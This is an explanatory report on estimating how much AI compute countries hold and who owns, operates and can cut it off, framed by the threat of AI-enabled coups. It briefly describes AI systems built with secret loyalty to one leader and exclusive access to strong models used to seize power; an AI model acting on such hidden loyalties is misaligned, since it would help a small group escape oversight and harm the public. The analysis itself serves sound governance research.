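# Measuring National Access to and Control over Frontier AI and Compute

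## What access and control mean, and what is being counted

The most capable AI systems run on specialised processors, called AI accelerators or AI chips, in large data centers. A few companies build the systems, own most of the chips and rent out both. Measuring national access and control means finding out who inside a country can use these systems, who can direct them and who can shut them off. The practical political question is how much AI a president, a faction in the army or a company could command if it wanted to use AI against the rest of the country, and who could refuse that group or switch the systems off.

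*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone who seized a state in the past needed many people to cooperate, from soldiers to clerks, and that those people could refuse. If AI can do their work, plotters no longer need their cooperation. One danger the paper describes is AI systems whose builders make them loyal to a single leader, openly or in secret. Another is exclusive access, in which a handful of executives or officials might have the strongest models for cyberattacks, weapons design and strategy while everyone else has weaker ones.

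Counting helps mainly with exclusive access, because chip shipments and government contracts for models often leave records, while a secret loyalty does not show up in such records. Measuring exclusive access also requires comparing what a group has with what others have. A few thousand chips under a general's command matter a good deal if nobody else in the country has any, but rather little if banks, universities and provincial governments can rent a hundred times as many. A count of chips alone could still miss a group with sole use of an unreleased model, because that group might need fewer chips than its opponents own.

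### From chip to user

Suppose an officer in a defense ministry asks an AI system to read intercepted messages and list the people organizing a strike. The officer types the request into an application that a contractor probably built. The application passes it to a model whose developer sets the terms of use. The model runs on servers that a cloud provider rents out, in a data center that another company may operate. The chips in those servers may belong to the cloud provider, the developer or a joint venture of investors. A vendor agreed to sell the chips, and a foreign government may have had to license the sale.

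| Point in the chain | Who may hold it | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Vendor, exporting government | Decline to sell, or to license the sale |
| Data center | Operator, landlord, joint venture | Cut the power or bar entry |
| Cloud service | Large or specialist cloud company | Close the account, or give the capacity to someone else |
| Model | Developer | Set terms, train the model to decline tasks, withdraw it |
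| Application | Contractor or in-house team | Log, filter or block requests |
| Request | The official who makes it | Disobey the order |

At the top of the AI industry, it is normal for one company to own the chips and another to use them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates the computing capacity, or compute, used by five frontier developers, meaning companies or institutes whose models are at or near the highest capability in the world. Two of the five, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they run on and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX, which has a frontier developer of its own, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, its direct competitors. Some suppliers also rent capacity themselves. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents from smaller cloud companies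 and supplies that capacity to its own customers, so a request can pass through two cloud companies before it reaches a chip.

The cloud provider's place in the middle gives it unusual leverage. Few providers operate at this scale because, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), training a large system requires chips in one physical place, which concentrates the work in very large facilities. The paper proposes that providers help regulate AI companies by checking who their customers are, much as banks do to help police money laundering. This may trouble anyone worried about a seizure of power, because a provider that can turn away dangerous customers can also turn away lawful ones, as can anyone able to give the provider orders.

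### Access, control and the power to cut off

Access is the ability to get AI work done at a given level of capability and scale. A journalist with a monthly subscription may be able to use one of the strongest models, but only for one person's worth of work. A ministry with many old chips and a weak model has scale but lacks capability.

Control is the ability to decide what AI capacity does, or to stop others from using it. The power to stop use needs to be recorded separately, because a party can have it without any other form of control. An electricity company, for example, can cut power to a data center without being able to run queries there. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) sets a stricter test for control over a system in operation: the ability to observe the system, make decisions about it, validate them and act on them.

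The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) shows that a government can have access to a frontier model without full control over it. The Department had access in every sense. Anthropic said the Department used its Claude models extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The Department wanted them for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Some of the limits were in the contract and others were in the model itself. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington observed that restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

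The developer did not have the rest of the control either. *Anthropic* (2026), an Axios article, covers a court filing in which the company said that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, it cannot see how they are used, has no technical means of intervening and has no "kill switch". The company had an interest in saying this in litigation, but the government later stopped disputing that it lacked a back door. Anthropic can cut off other customers. By its own account, it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to end the use of Claude by firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Its power over each customer depended on the arrangements under which that customer ran the model. On the stricter test, Anthropic set the rules for the Pentagon in advance but could not then observe or act, while the Pentagon could do both within those rules.

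The Pentagon did have the power to stop buying from Anthropic. In March 2026 it declared the company a supply-chain risk and began a six-month phase-out. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but that retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Being able to drop a supplier does not give the Pentagon control over what it does, however, and even the decision to drop Anthropic was challenged in court. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. Defense News's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that in September the Washington court upheld another designation, made under a different statute, by two votes to one. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's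 Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) reported that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. Throughout the autumn, it would have been hard to record whether the executive can punish a developer for its terms of use as a simple yes or no.

The judges in the majority worried that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of a military operation. Someone worried about coups would count the same thing, a developer's ability to make its model refuse, as a safeguard. Measurement can establish who is able to refuse, at which point in the chain, and whether the refusal would hold, but it cannot settle which view is right.

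### The units

Compute can mean the capacity available for AI or the amount of calculation a task takes. The amount of calculation is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. A chip's capacity is measured in operations per second, so multiplying it by time gives the amount of calculation. Nvidia rates its H100, now a common reference for comparing chips, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would perform roughly 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations in a day, though real workloads run well below the rated speed.

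The H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a unit that expresses a chip's computing power as a multiple of an H100's. To count a stock of chips in H100e, Epoch AI divides the chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them come to about 2.3 million H100e. The unit allows different kinds of chips to be added together, but it leaves out memory and the connections between chips, both of which affect how much work a cluster actually does.

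US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100 on 8-bit numbers, that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The chip runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same, and a vendor gains nothing by quoting its speed at a different precision.

Companies and governments often disclose a facility's electrical power but not its chips, so megawatts serve as a stand-in for computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 71,000 of them. Ignoring cooling and other overheads, an easy mistake, would raise the estimate to 143,000.

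The amount of compute per gigawatt also rises as chips improve. OpenAI has disclosed power figures of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates its compute on the same dates at 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e. That works out to about 515,000 H100e per gigawatt at the start and 920,000 at the end. Power grew between nine and ten times over, while compute grew seventeen times. These figures are not an independent check on the conversion from power to compute, because Epoch AI based its estimates partly on the power disclosures. Its 90% interval for the end of 2025 is also wide, from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e.

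Training produces a model, and inference is running it. Many chips can do either, and OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the rest for research and training. If a model is open-weight, anyone with enough hardware can download its trained parameters and run it, and the developer can no longer withdraw it.

### Why a national total is only a start

In 2023 the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* found that no country had sufficient data on its own AI compute. Estimates from outside government now fill some of the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the shares at 75% and 15%. The two estimates agree on the ranking, but CSET's figure for China is about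 50% higher. Any such figure needs a date, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI.

Even a perfect national total would describe a territory, while the question concerns the people and organisations inside it. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This figure counts chips by owner, including those in American companies' many data centers abroad, whereas the 72% located in the United States counts chips by where they went. Neither figure measures what the US government could order those companies to do. In Epoch AI's ownership data, "China" means companies based in mainland China. It should not be read as the Chinese state, because how far the state controls those companies is one of the hardest questions in the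 field.

Much of the policy debate treats the country as a single actor. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a range of strategies for improving a country's capacity to make independent decisions about AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of the term, only one of which is effective control by the authorities inside a state. Tanner and colleagues also warn that sovereign systems can become tools of digital authoritarianism at home. That warning is central here because national totals cannot show whether anyone inside a country is able to block its government's use of AI. A government that rents its AI from abroad has a supplier that might refuse it. If the same government buys its own chips and runs its own models, the country becomes more independent, but the supplier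 can no longer block the government's use.

The measurement therefore starts with hardware and moves towards people. The first step is to count the chips a country has, and the second is to identify their owner, operator and user, who may all differ. The next steps are to check export licenses, which can restrict who may use the chips, and to test whether a foreign provider could cut the country off. The measurement then covers models, including which developers the country has and what its government has contracted for. Two adjustments follow, a choice between training and inference compute and an allowance for open-weight models. The state's role comes next, which covers the compute that governments own, the difficult case of China, and the legal powers that let officials command what they do not own. A concentration index is worth calculating once these steps are complete. The United Arab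 Emirates, which imports large numbers of American chips, is a good country on which to try the whole sequence.

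## Estimating how many AI chips a country has

Without adequate official counts, analysts estimate a country's stock of AI chips from indirect evidence. They can start from worldwide sales and use customs records to work out where the chips went. They can look for individual data centers in satellite images and planning files. Or they can compile lists of clusters (groups of chips wired together to act as one machine) from public announcements. The sales and customs method is the best starting point for most countries because it is the only one that tries to account for every chip. The other two methods work better as checks on it.

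### Sales and customs records

Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips make up the large majority of the world's AI compute. These companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how the numbers are estimated instead. For AMD, it estimates how much data-center revenue came from AI chips and divides that by an estimated price. AMD reported $4.34 billion of data-center revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the paper attributes $1.7 to $2.4 billion of it to AI chips. One of AMD's newest models sold for $22,000 to $25,000. If AMD had sold only that model, it would have sold between 68,000 and 109,000 chips, and uncertainty about the mix of models widens the range. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation many times with different random values for each input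 to produce a median and an interval.

Estimates for the other companies start from different data. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so its estimate starts from Broadcom's revenue. For Huawei, You and colleagues rely on other analysts, whose figures differ widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Their own estimate for that year is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The interval is this narrow only because they excluded the Commerce figure, which they think may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

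The sales data give a world total, and customs records help divide it among countries. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released on October 27, 2026, combines trade records with data on domestic production. It is the source of the 72% figure for the United States and the figure of about 10% for China, which includes chips that China makes itself. In the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, 何 (2026) explains that the method works because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, the stage at which a factory joins the processor to its memory. Taiwan's export records therefore cover most of the world's supply when it is first shipped.

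A country's share of AI chips can differ from its share of computing power. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, according to 何, but 10% of the computing power, because it depends on slower chips. The average chip in China must therefore be about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

The US share also depends on the period measured. It was 78% for the first half of 2026, but 72% for the whole period since 2022. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, chips delivered in the first half of 2026 make up about 45% of all those delivered since 2022, so the US share before 2026 must have been around 67% to give an average of 72%. Because the 72% figure averages over more than four years, it understates the current US share of new chips.

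One problem with customs records is that their product codes don't isolate AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* uses code 854231 as a proxy for them, but that code covers all sorts of processors, and world imports under it had already reached $327 billion in 2021, before the AI boom. Finer codes give economists a better measure. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh used a language model to sort the ten-digit codes in US trade data and found that goods for building and running AI infrastructure made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Although this figure is a good measure of the boom, it is a poor way to count chips because it includes the other goods that go into a data center.

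Chips also cross borders inside other products. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calculates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chips on net to meet its needs, yet US customs records only $40 billion of chip imports, or 3% of the world's. Most of the missing chips presumably arrive in finished computers, phones and cars. An AI chip may leave Taiwan, go into a server in Mexico and enter the United States as a Mexican computer. Counting only chip imports would miss it, and adding up every border crossing would count it twice.

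Analysts usually correct for double counting by subtracting a country's chip exports from the sum of its imports and domestic production. Without this correction, a chip shipped through Hong Kong to mainland China would count as an import twice, because UN data treat Hong Kong as separate from China. But the correction works only if the place the chip passes through records its exports properly.

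### Mirror trade data

Taiwan exported $3.4 million worth of computers to Malaysia in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia may have been building data centers, passing servers on to China, or both, and its import figures don't show which.

Analysts can check a country's trade records against mirror data, which are its trading partners' records of the same shipments. Any shipment between two countries should appear as an export in one country's records and an import in the other's. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An analyst who used Malaysia's records to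 subtract re-exports would still attribute to Malaysia $3.2 billion of servers that had gone to China.

Some mismatch is normal. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporters leave them out, but that adds only a few percent and could not produce a sixfold difference. A better innocent explanation is that importers often record where a product was made, while exporters record where they sent it. China could list a server assembled in Malaysia as Malaysian even if it came through Singapore. The servers may also have held chips that the export rules allow. Juniewicz's title claims only that the data are consistent with smuggling, which seems right.

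Seizures suggest how an export could be missing from the exporting country's trade statistics but appear in the importing country's. In June 2026 Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit, that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they caught another shipment, declared as electric components and also bound for another Asian country, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Had these shipments got through, Malaysia would not have recorded them as server exports, but the importing country would have recorded them as server imports if they were declared honestly there.

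The $3.2 billion would buy about 128,000 H100e at $25,000 per H100, a typical price in the smuggling cases that Epoch AI has collected. It would buy about 180,000 if spent on the mix of newer chips in the largest of those cases. Tracing individual shipments has turned up far less. The research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in all, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so its work is good evidence of the routes but is little help in estimating the volume.

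### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the volume of chips smuggled into China in two ways. One uses evidence of chips being diverted from legitimate supply chains outside China. The other uses evidence of resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers need to make themselves known to buyers. Nearly every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then resold, so the two totals should roughly agree.

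Epoch AI added up the chip diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of that total. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, equal to about 141,000 H100e. The other concerns chips apparently missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, and the Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, although it also alleges that most of the orders ended up there. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case, and it reduces the overall total by about another 20% to account for inaccurate reporting.

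Epoch AI then has to guess how much smuggling nobody has noticed. It assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged total really reached China, the true total is 600,000 at 25% detection, 1.5 million at 10%, and under 190,000 at 80%. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone therefore gives a range nearly as wide as that of the full diversion estimate, which has a median of 530,000 and runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

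The resale model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100, though their reporters spoke to only 25 and 11 of them, respectively. The model assumes that 38 to 150 sellers each sold 204 to 12,000 chips that year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 145,000. For 2024 and 2025 together, with wider assumptions for 2025, the model gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

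Epoch AI combines the two models by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion model. This gives the published median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is proportionally narrower than either model's own, which is justified only to the extent that the models' errors are independent. The models share some evidence, since five cases appear on both lists and the Financial Times' reporting on resale may describe some of the same servers as the Supermicro indictment. A more cautious estimate could use the lowest and highest bounds from the two models, 180,000 to 2.3 million.

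Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with this one. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100e, building on work by the Center for a New American Security. Epoch AI's median is higher largely because it assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest chips. Counted in chips, Epoch AI's median is 466,000, which is easy to confuse with ChinaTalk's H100e figure because the two numbers are close. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, and reading that as H100e would give a figure about 30% below Epoch AI's median. Epoch AI's estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

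### Counting site by site

A large data center is hard to hide. It needs a building permit, a grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment, which is visible from above. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so an analyst can estimate a building's power from its cooling units. The analyst can then check this figure against permits and utility filings and use it to estimate the number of chips. Overhead images taken over time show when each building was finished.

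By July 2026 Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 very large sites, some operating and some under construction, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives this as roughly 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide, which implies a world total of about 44 million. A survey of these sites therefore misses almost three quarters of the world's compute, and more if the 12 million includes unfinished buildings. Only three of the sites are in China. This method undercounts the chips of a country that spreads them over many smaller data centers.

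Site counts are most useful where sales data are weak. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data center in the world. Amazon does not disclose its chip volumes, so You and colleagues used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two campuses in Indiana and Mississippi held about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips by January 2026, or roughly 870,000 H100e. They judged from revenue growth and supply-chain reports that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips, and so put the total at 2 to 3 million. Because the Amazon figure in the sales data is scaled up from a site estimate, agreement between the two methods on Amazon is no reason to trust either one more.

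### From megawatts to H100e

Site work usually yields a figure in megawatts. To convert it, divide the site's power by what each chip draws, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, and multiply by the chip's speed relative to an H100. With Epoch AI's allowance of twice the chips' rated power, three generations of Nvidia chips give very different results for a 100-megawatt site:

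| Chip | Rated power | Chips at 100 MW | Speed in H100e | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 W | 125,000 | 0.32 | 40,000 |
| H100 | 700 W | 71,000 | 1 | 71,000 |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 50,000 | 2.5 | 125,000 |

The same power supply can support three times as much compute with B200s as with A100s, even though the site holds fewer than half as many chips. An analyst who does not know the chip generation should report the full range, or narrow it using the construction date. The overhead is also uncertain. If the facility drew only 1.5 times its chips' rated power, every total in the table would rise by a third.

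One shortcut for converting a site's power into a chip count is to divide the world's AI power use by its AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* accompanied a January 2026 estimate of 15 million H100e drawing over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.67 kilowatts per H100e. An H100 uses 0.7 kilowatts on its own and 1.4 with its server and cooling. The average is lower partly because newer chips are more efficient, with a B200 using only 0.4 kilowatts per H100e. But even a B200 needs 0.8 with overheads, so the 10 gigawatts appears to cover the chips alone. Applying 0.67 to a whole facility would put 150,000 H100e in a 100-megawatt site, more than it could run if it were full of B200s. OpenAI's disclosed power and estimated compute at the end of 2025 give about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, which is more believable for a mixed fleet.

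Power figures also need a label stating what they measure. A permit sets how much a company may build and a grid connection sets how much power it may draw, but neither shows how many of the racks hold chips.

### Lists of known clusters

Before the sales and customs data existed, the standard source was Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used news reports, company announcements and similar records to list about 500 AI clusters from 2019 to 2025. The United States had about 75% of the total performance on the list and China 15%. CSET reports the same shares, which may well come from this list.

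The list covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI cluster capacity, so both shares reflect what companies and governments had chosen to publicize. American companies advertise their clusters to attract customers and investors, while Chinese companies have had reasons to keep quiet about theirs since the export controls began. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted Epoch AI's cluster data, but labelled the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they lacked information.

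The list is still useful for studying past trends. Epoch AI's sales data go back only to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest, whereas Pilz and colleagues show that companies' share of listed performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025 as the shares of governments and universities shrank. Some of that rise could reflect companies announcing more, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large change. The shift matters for research on concentration of power because companies now own most of the capacity a government might want to command.

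### Why published US shares differ

Published figures for the US share range from just over half to more than three quarters. The lowest, from the market research firm Synergy Research Group in 2025, is 54% of the capacity of hyperscale data centers, which the largest cloud and internet companies run.

| US share | What it is a share of | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 54% (Synergy) | Power capacity of hyperscale data centers, for all kinds of computing | 2025 |
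| 72% (Epoch AI) | Computing power of AI chips, by where they ended up | Deliveries since 2022 |
| 78% (Epoch AI) | The same | First half of 2026 |
| About 75% (Pilz and colleagues) | Performance of publicly known AI clusters | 2025 |

Synergy's figure is lower mainly because it includes the ordinary servers that store files and run websites, which companies spread around the world to be near their users. It also counts megawatts, so a hall of new AI chips counts the same as a hall of old machines that uses as much power. Both choices make it the wrong figure for judging who could command frontier AI.

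The 72% and the 75% are close partly by luck, since one is an estimate for all chips and the other describes a small, unrepresentative sample. People often repeat such figures without saying what they cover. IFP, a Washington think tank, writes that roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is deployed in the United States. That figure could come from a list of clusters or from an earlier Epoch AI estimate for the end of 2025, which was also about 75%.

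Published figures for China's share vary even more in relative terms, from 15% of listed clusters to about 10% of chips by destination and just over 5% by ownership. The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips.

### Old, idle and overrated chips

Every total so far counts chips sold or delivered. Some of these chips no longer run, some do not run yet, and some run well below their rated performance.

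Retiring every AI chip more than three years old would reduce the world's total computing capacity by only about 3%, because that capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year. Retirements matter more for a country whose purchases have stagnated. If it bought the same amount of compute every year for five years, 40% of its stock would be more than three years old.

Idle chips can be a bigger problem. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so this stockpile is nearly as large as the median estimate of everything smuggled through 2025. Whether it counts as Chinese depends on how the analyst treats Hong Kong, and nobody can use it while approval is pending. Ordinary delays also leave chips idle on a smaller scale, as when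 Amazon buys chips months before the building is ready for them.

Rated speed is also misleading because it ignores memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an Inference Performance Index that accounts for both. By that index, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models on long, multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated compute grew 2.6-fold. The average H100e could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier, so a country stuck with older chips has fallen further behind than its H100e total suggests. For some Chinese chips, even the rated speed is a guess. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for its 910C, so You and colleagues assume it is double the 16-bit speed.

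### Reporting a range

For example, Epoch AI's smuggling report can be used to estimate mainland China's share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In the report, the alleged smuggling total of nearly 300,000 H100e equals a quarter of what China had imported legally or produced, so the legal stock was about 1.2 million. Adding the interval for smuggled compute gives 1.5 to 2.8 million H100e, with a middle value of about 1.9 million. The report also equates 660,000 H100e with roughly 3% of the world's compute, which implies a world total of about 22 million. China's share is therefore between 7% and 13%, with a middle value a little over 8%.

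Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the legal stock and the world total as exact. Adding all the high values together, and then all the low ones, would make it too wide, since the inputs are unlikely to all err in the same direction. A simulation that varies the inputs together, as Epoch AI's does, handles this better, provided that the analyst publishes the most important assumption, which here is the detection rate.

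To calculate a country's share, the national stock and the world total have to be for the same date. The world total doubled from 22 million at the end of 2025 to 44 million by July 2026, which agrees well with Emberson's estimate of a doubling every seven months. Dividing China's 2025 stock by the July 2026 total would wrongly cut its share to about 4%. Anyone publishing a range should state its date and unit, whether it includes smuggled and undelivered chips, and whether it counts Hong Kong as part of China.

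Checking an estimate of a country's chips against an independent estimate is more useful than making the first one more precise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* pairs a count of chips from every source of supply with a separate estimate of how much compute China's AI companies would need to train and serve their models. If the ranges from two such estimates overlap, it is reasonable to look for the true figure in the overlap. If they do not, at least one rests on a bad assumption, so it is better to report both than to average them.

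Uncertainty about the national total also makes any one group's share of it uncertain. A ministry with 200,000 H100e would hold 13% of China's compute using the low estimate of the total, but 7% using the high estimate.

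## Deciding whose compute it is

Anyone adding up a country's AI chips has to decide which chips belong to it. That can depend on where a chip is located or on who owns, operates, uses or supplied it. An Nvidia chip that Microsoft owns, runs and uses in Virginia counts as American by all of these criteria. A chip in Malaysia that a Singaporean company bought from Nvidia and rents to a Chinese company could count as Malaysian, Singaporean, Chinese or American.

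Each of these answers is valid because it identifies a different kind of power over the chain from chip to user. Location matters because a government can send police to a data center on its own soil, whoever owns it. The supplier's power is more limited, since chips it has already delivered keep running. Who uses and operates the chips matters most for judging whether a small group could turn AI against the rest of its country, but the data on use are much worse than the data on location.

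### The census of cloud regions

The main public data on location come from a census of cloud regions, the named places where a cloud provider runs data centers and sells capacity. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) reports the first such census, taken in October 2023. Public cloud customers have to pick a region and can see which chips it offers, so the data could be collected without the providers' help. The census covered six providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) because together they hold most of the market, both worldwide and in each part of the world. It recorded which of five Nvidia models each region offered and left out custom chips such as Google's TPUs. It found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries had AI chips.

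The OECD has since adopted the method. Its paper *The geography of AI compute* describes a version with nine providers, which account for over 70% of world spending on public cloud. The current version, documented in the OECD's *AI compute*, queries the providers' systems automatically and counts availability zones, which are smaller units within a region. It covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the European provider Exoscale. It does not yet cover Huawei, one of China's largest clouds, or Oracle and CoreWeave, two of OpenAI's main suppliers, but the OECD plans to add all three.

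The OECD sorts chips into four tiers. Tier 1 chips can train models, adapt existing ones (fine-tuning) and run them. Tier 2 chips can fine-tune and run models, Tier 3 chips can only run them, and Tier 4 chips aren't useful for AI. Each zone gets the tier of its best chip, so a zone with one A100 gets the same tier as a zone with 100,000 of the much faster B200s.

A count of regions therefore does not measure quantity, and it can be badly misleading. In 2023, China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 22, yet the import data described earlier indicate that the United States had about seven times China's computing power. Counting only regions that offered the H100, then the best chip on the market, puts the United States ahead with eight, against one in the Netherlands and none in China. This count ranks the United States above China correctly but still does not show how large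 the gap is. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, three of them from the large cloud companies, and none could or would say how many chips a region holds. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably have more of any given chip than regions elsewhere, so including quantities would widen the American lead.

The census is better suited to the narrower question of whether a company or university can rent a chip good enough for training without leaving the country. It covers only the public cloud, so it leaves out clusters that companies build for themselves. SpaceX is not among the providers, so its Colossus 2 site does not appear. The census also does not record where customers are. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* describes Kenyan startups that work at night to rent overseas capacity more cheaply. Counting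 compute by location attributes none of that capacity to Kenya. This trade is large, and the World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports.

### Territory, provider and chip vendor

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) used a later census to separate three levels of what governments call compute sovereignty: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that sell the chips. The census covered three providers each from the United States, China and Europe. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, it found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training.

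The territorial figures below come from ITPro and the company figures from The Decoder. The company figure in the EU row covers European providers in general.

| | Regions with AI chips on its territory | Regions with AI chips that its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 (20%) | 87 (66%) |
| China | 22 (17%) | 39 (30%) |
| European Union | 27 (20%) | 6 (5%) |
| Everywhere else | 57 (43%) | 0 |

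The EU hosts about as many regions as the United States, but foreign companies must run at least 21 of the EU's 27, because European providers run only six worldwide. American companies run 87 regions, at least 61 of them outside the United States, and Chinese companies run 39, at least 17 of them outside China. Counting regions by provider instead of by territory triples the American share and cuts the European share by more than three quarters.

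ITPro quotes the paper's conclusion that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have domestic data centers run by their own companies. This result partly reflects which providers the census covered. It included none from Japan, South Korea or India, so those countries could not have qualified, however many chips their companies run. The paper acknowledges that small local clouds it does not count may add meaningful capacity.

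Only the United States and China have their own chip vendors. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* puts the American vendors' share at over 95%. Since the census cannot count chips, this is presumably the share of regions that rely on American chips, and it should not be read as a share of computing power. Taiwan's factories make the vast majority of the chips, but Taiwan does not count at the vendor level because the measure is based on who sells the chips.

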